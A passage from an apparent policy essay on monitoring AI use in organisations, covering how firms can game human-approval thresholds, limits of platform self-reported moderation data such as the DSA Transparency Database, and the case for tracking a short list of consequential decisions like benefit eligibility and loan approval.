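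Gaming is harder to prevent. If the published level is 50%, an organisation can stay below it by having an employee click "approve" on just over half of its decisions. The moderation log depends heavily on the platforms that report to it. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examined 1.58 billion decisions self-reported by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Earlier studies that it cites had found platforms failing to comply and flaws in the database's structure. Consistency checks catch careless errors but not consistent misreporting. Seeding errors is more robust because it tests what reviewers do, provided that someone outside the organisation runs the test.

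Coarse data are enough for some purposes. The climate responds to the total carbon that permafrost releases, regardless of which hillside collapsed, and an economist estimating AI's effect on national output may not need to know which bank automated its loans. If a new model made most organisations change in the same month, the total would also show that, but only after it had happened.

The argument is much weaker where the damage falls on particular people or where a decision is hard to reverse. A low national average doesn't help someone whose benefit claim is wrongly refused, just as the national number of telephone operators didn't help an operator in a town that had converted. This is a reason to track a short list of consequential decisions, recorded for each organisation along with the supplier, rather than cover all 200 cells equally. The list would include benefit eligibility, loan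 approval and the release of new AI models, while the wording of advertisements could stay in the general survey.
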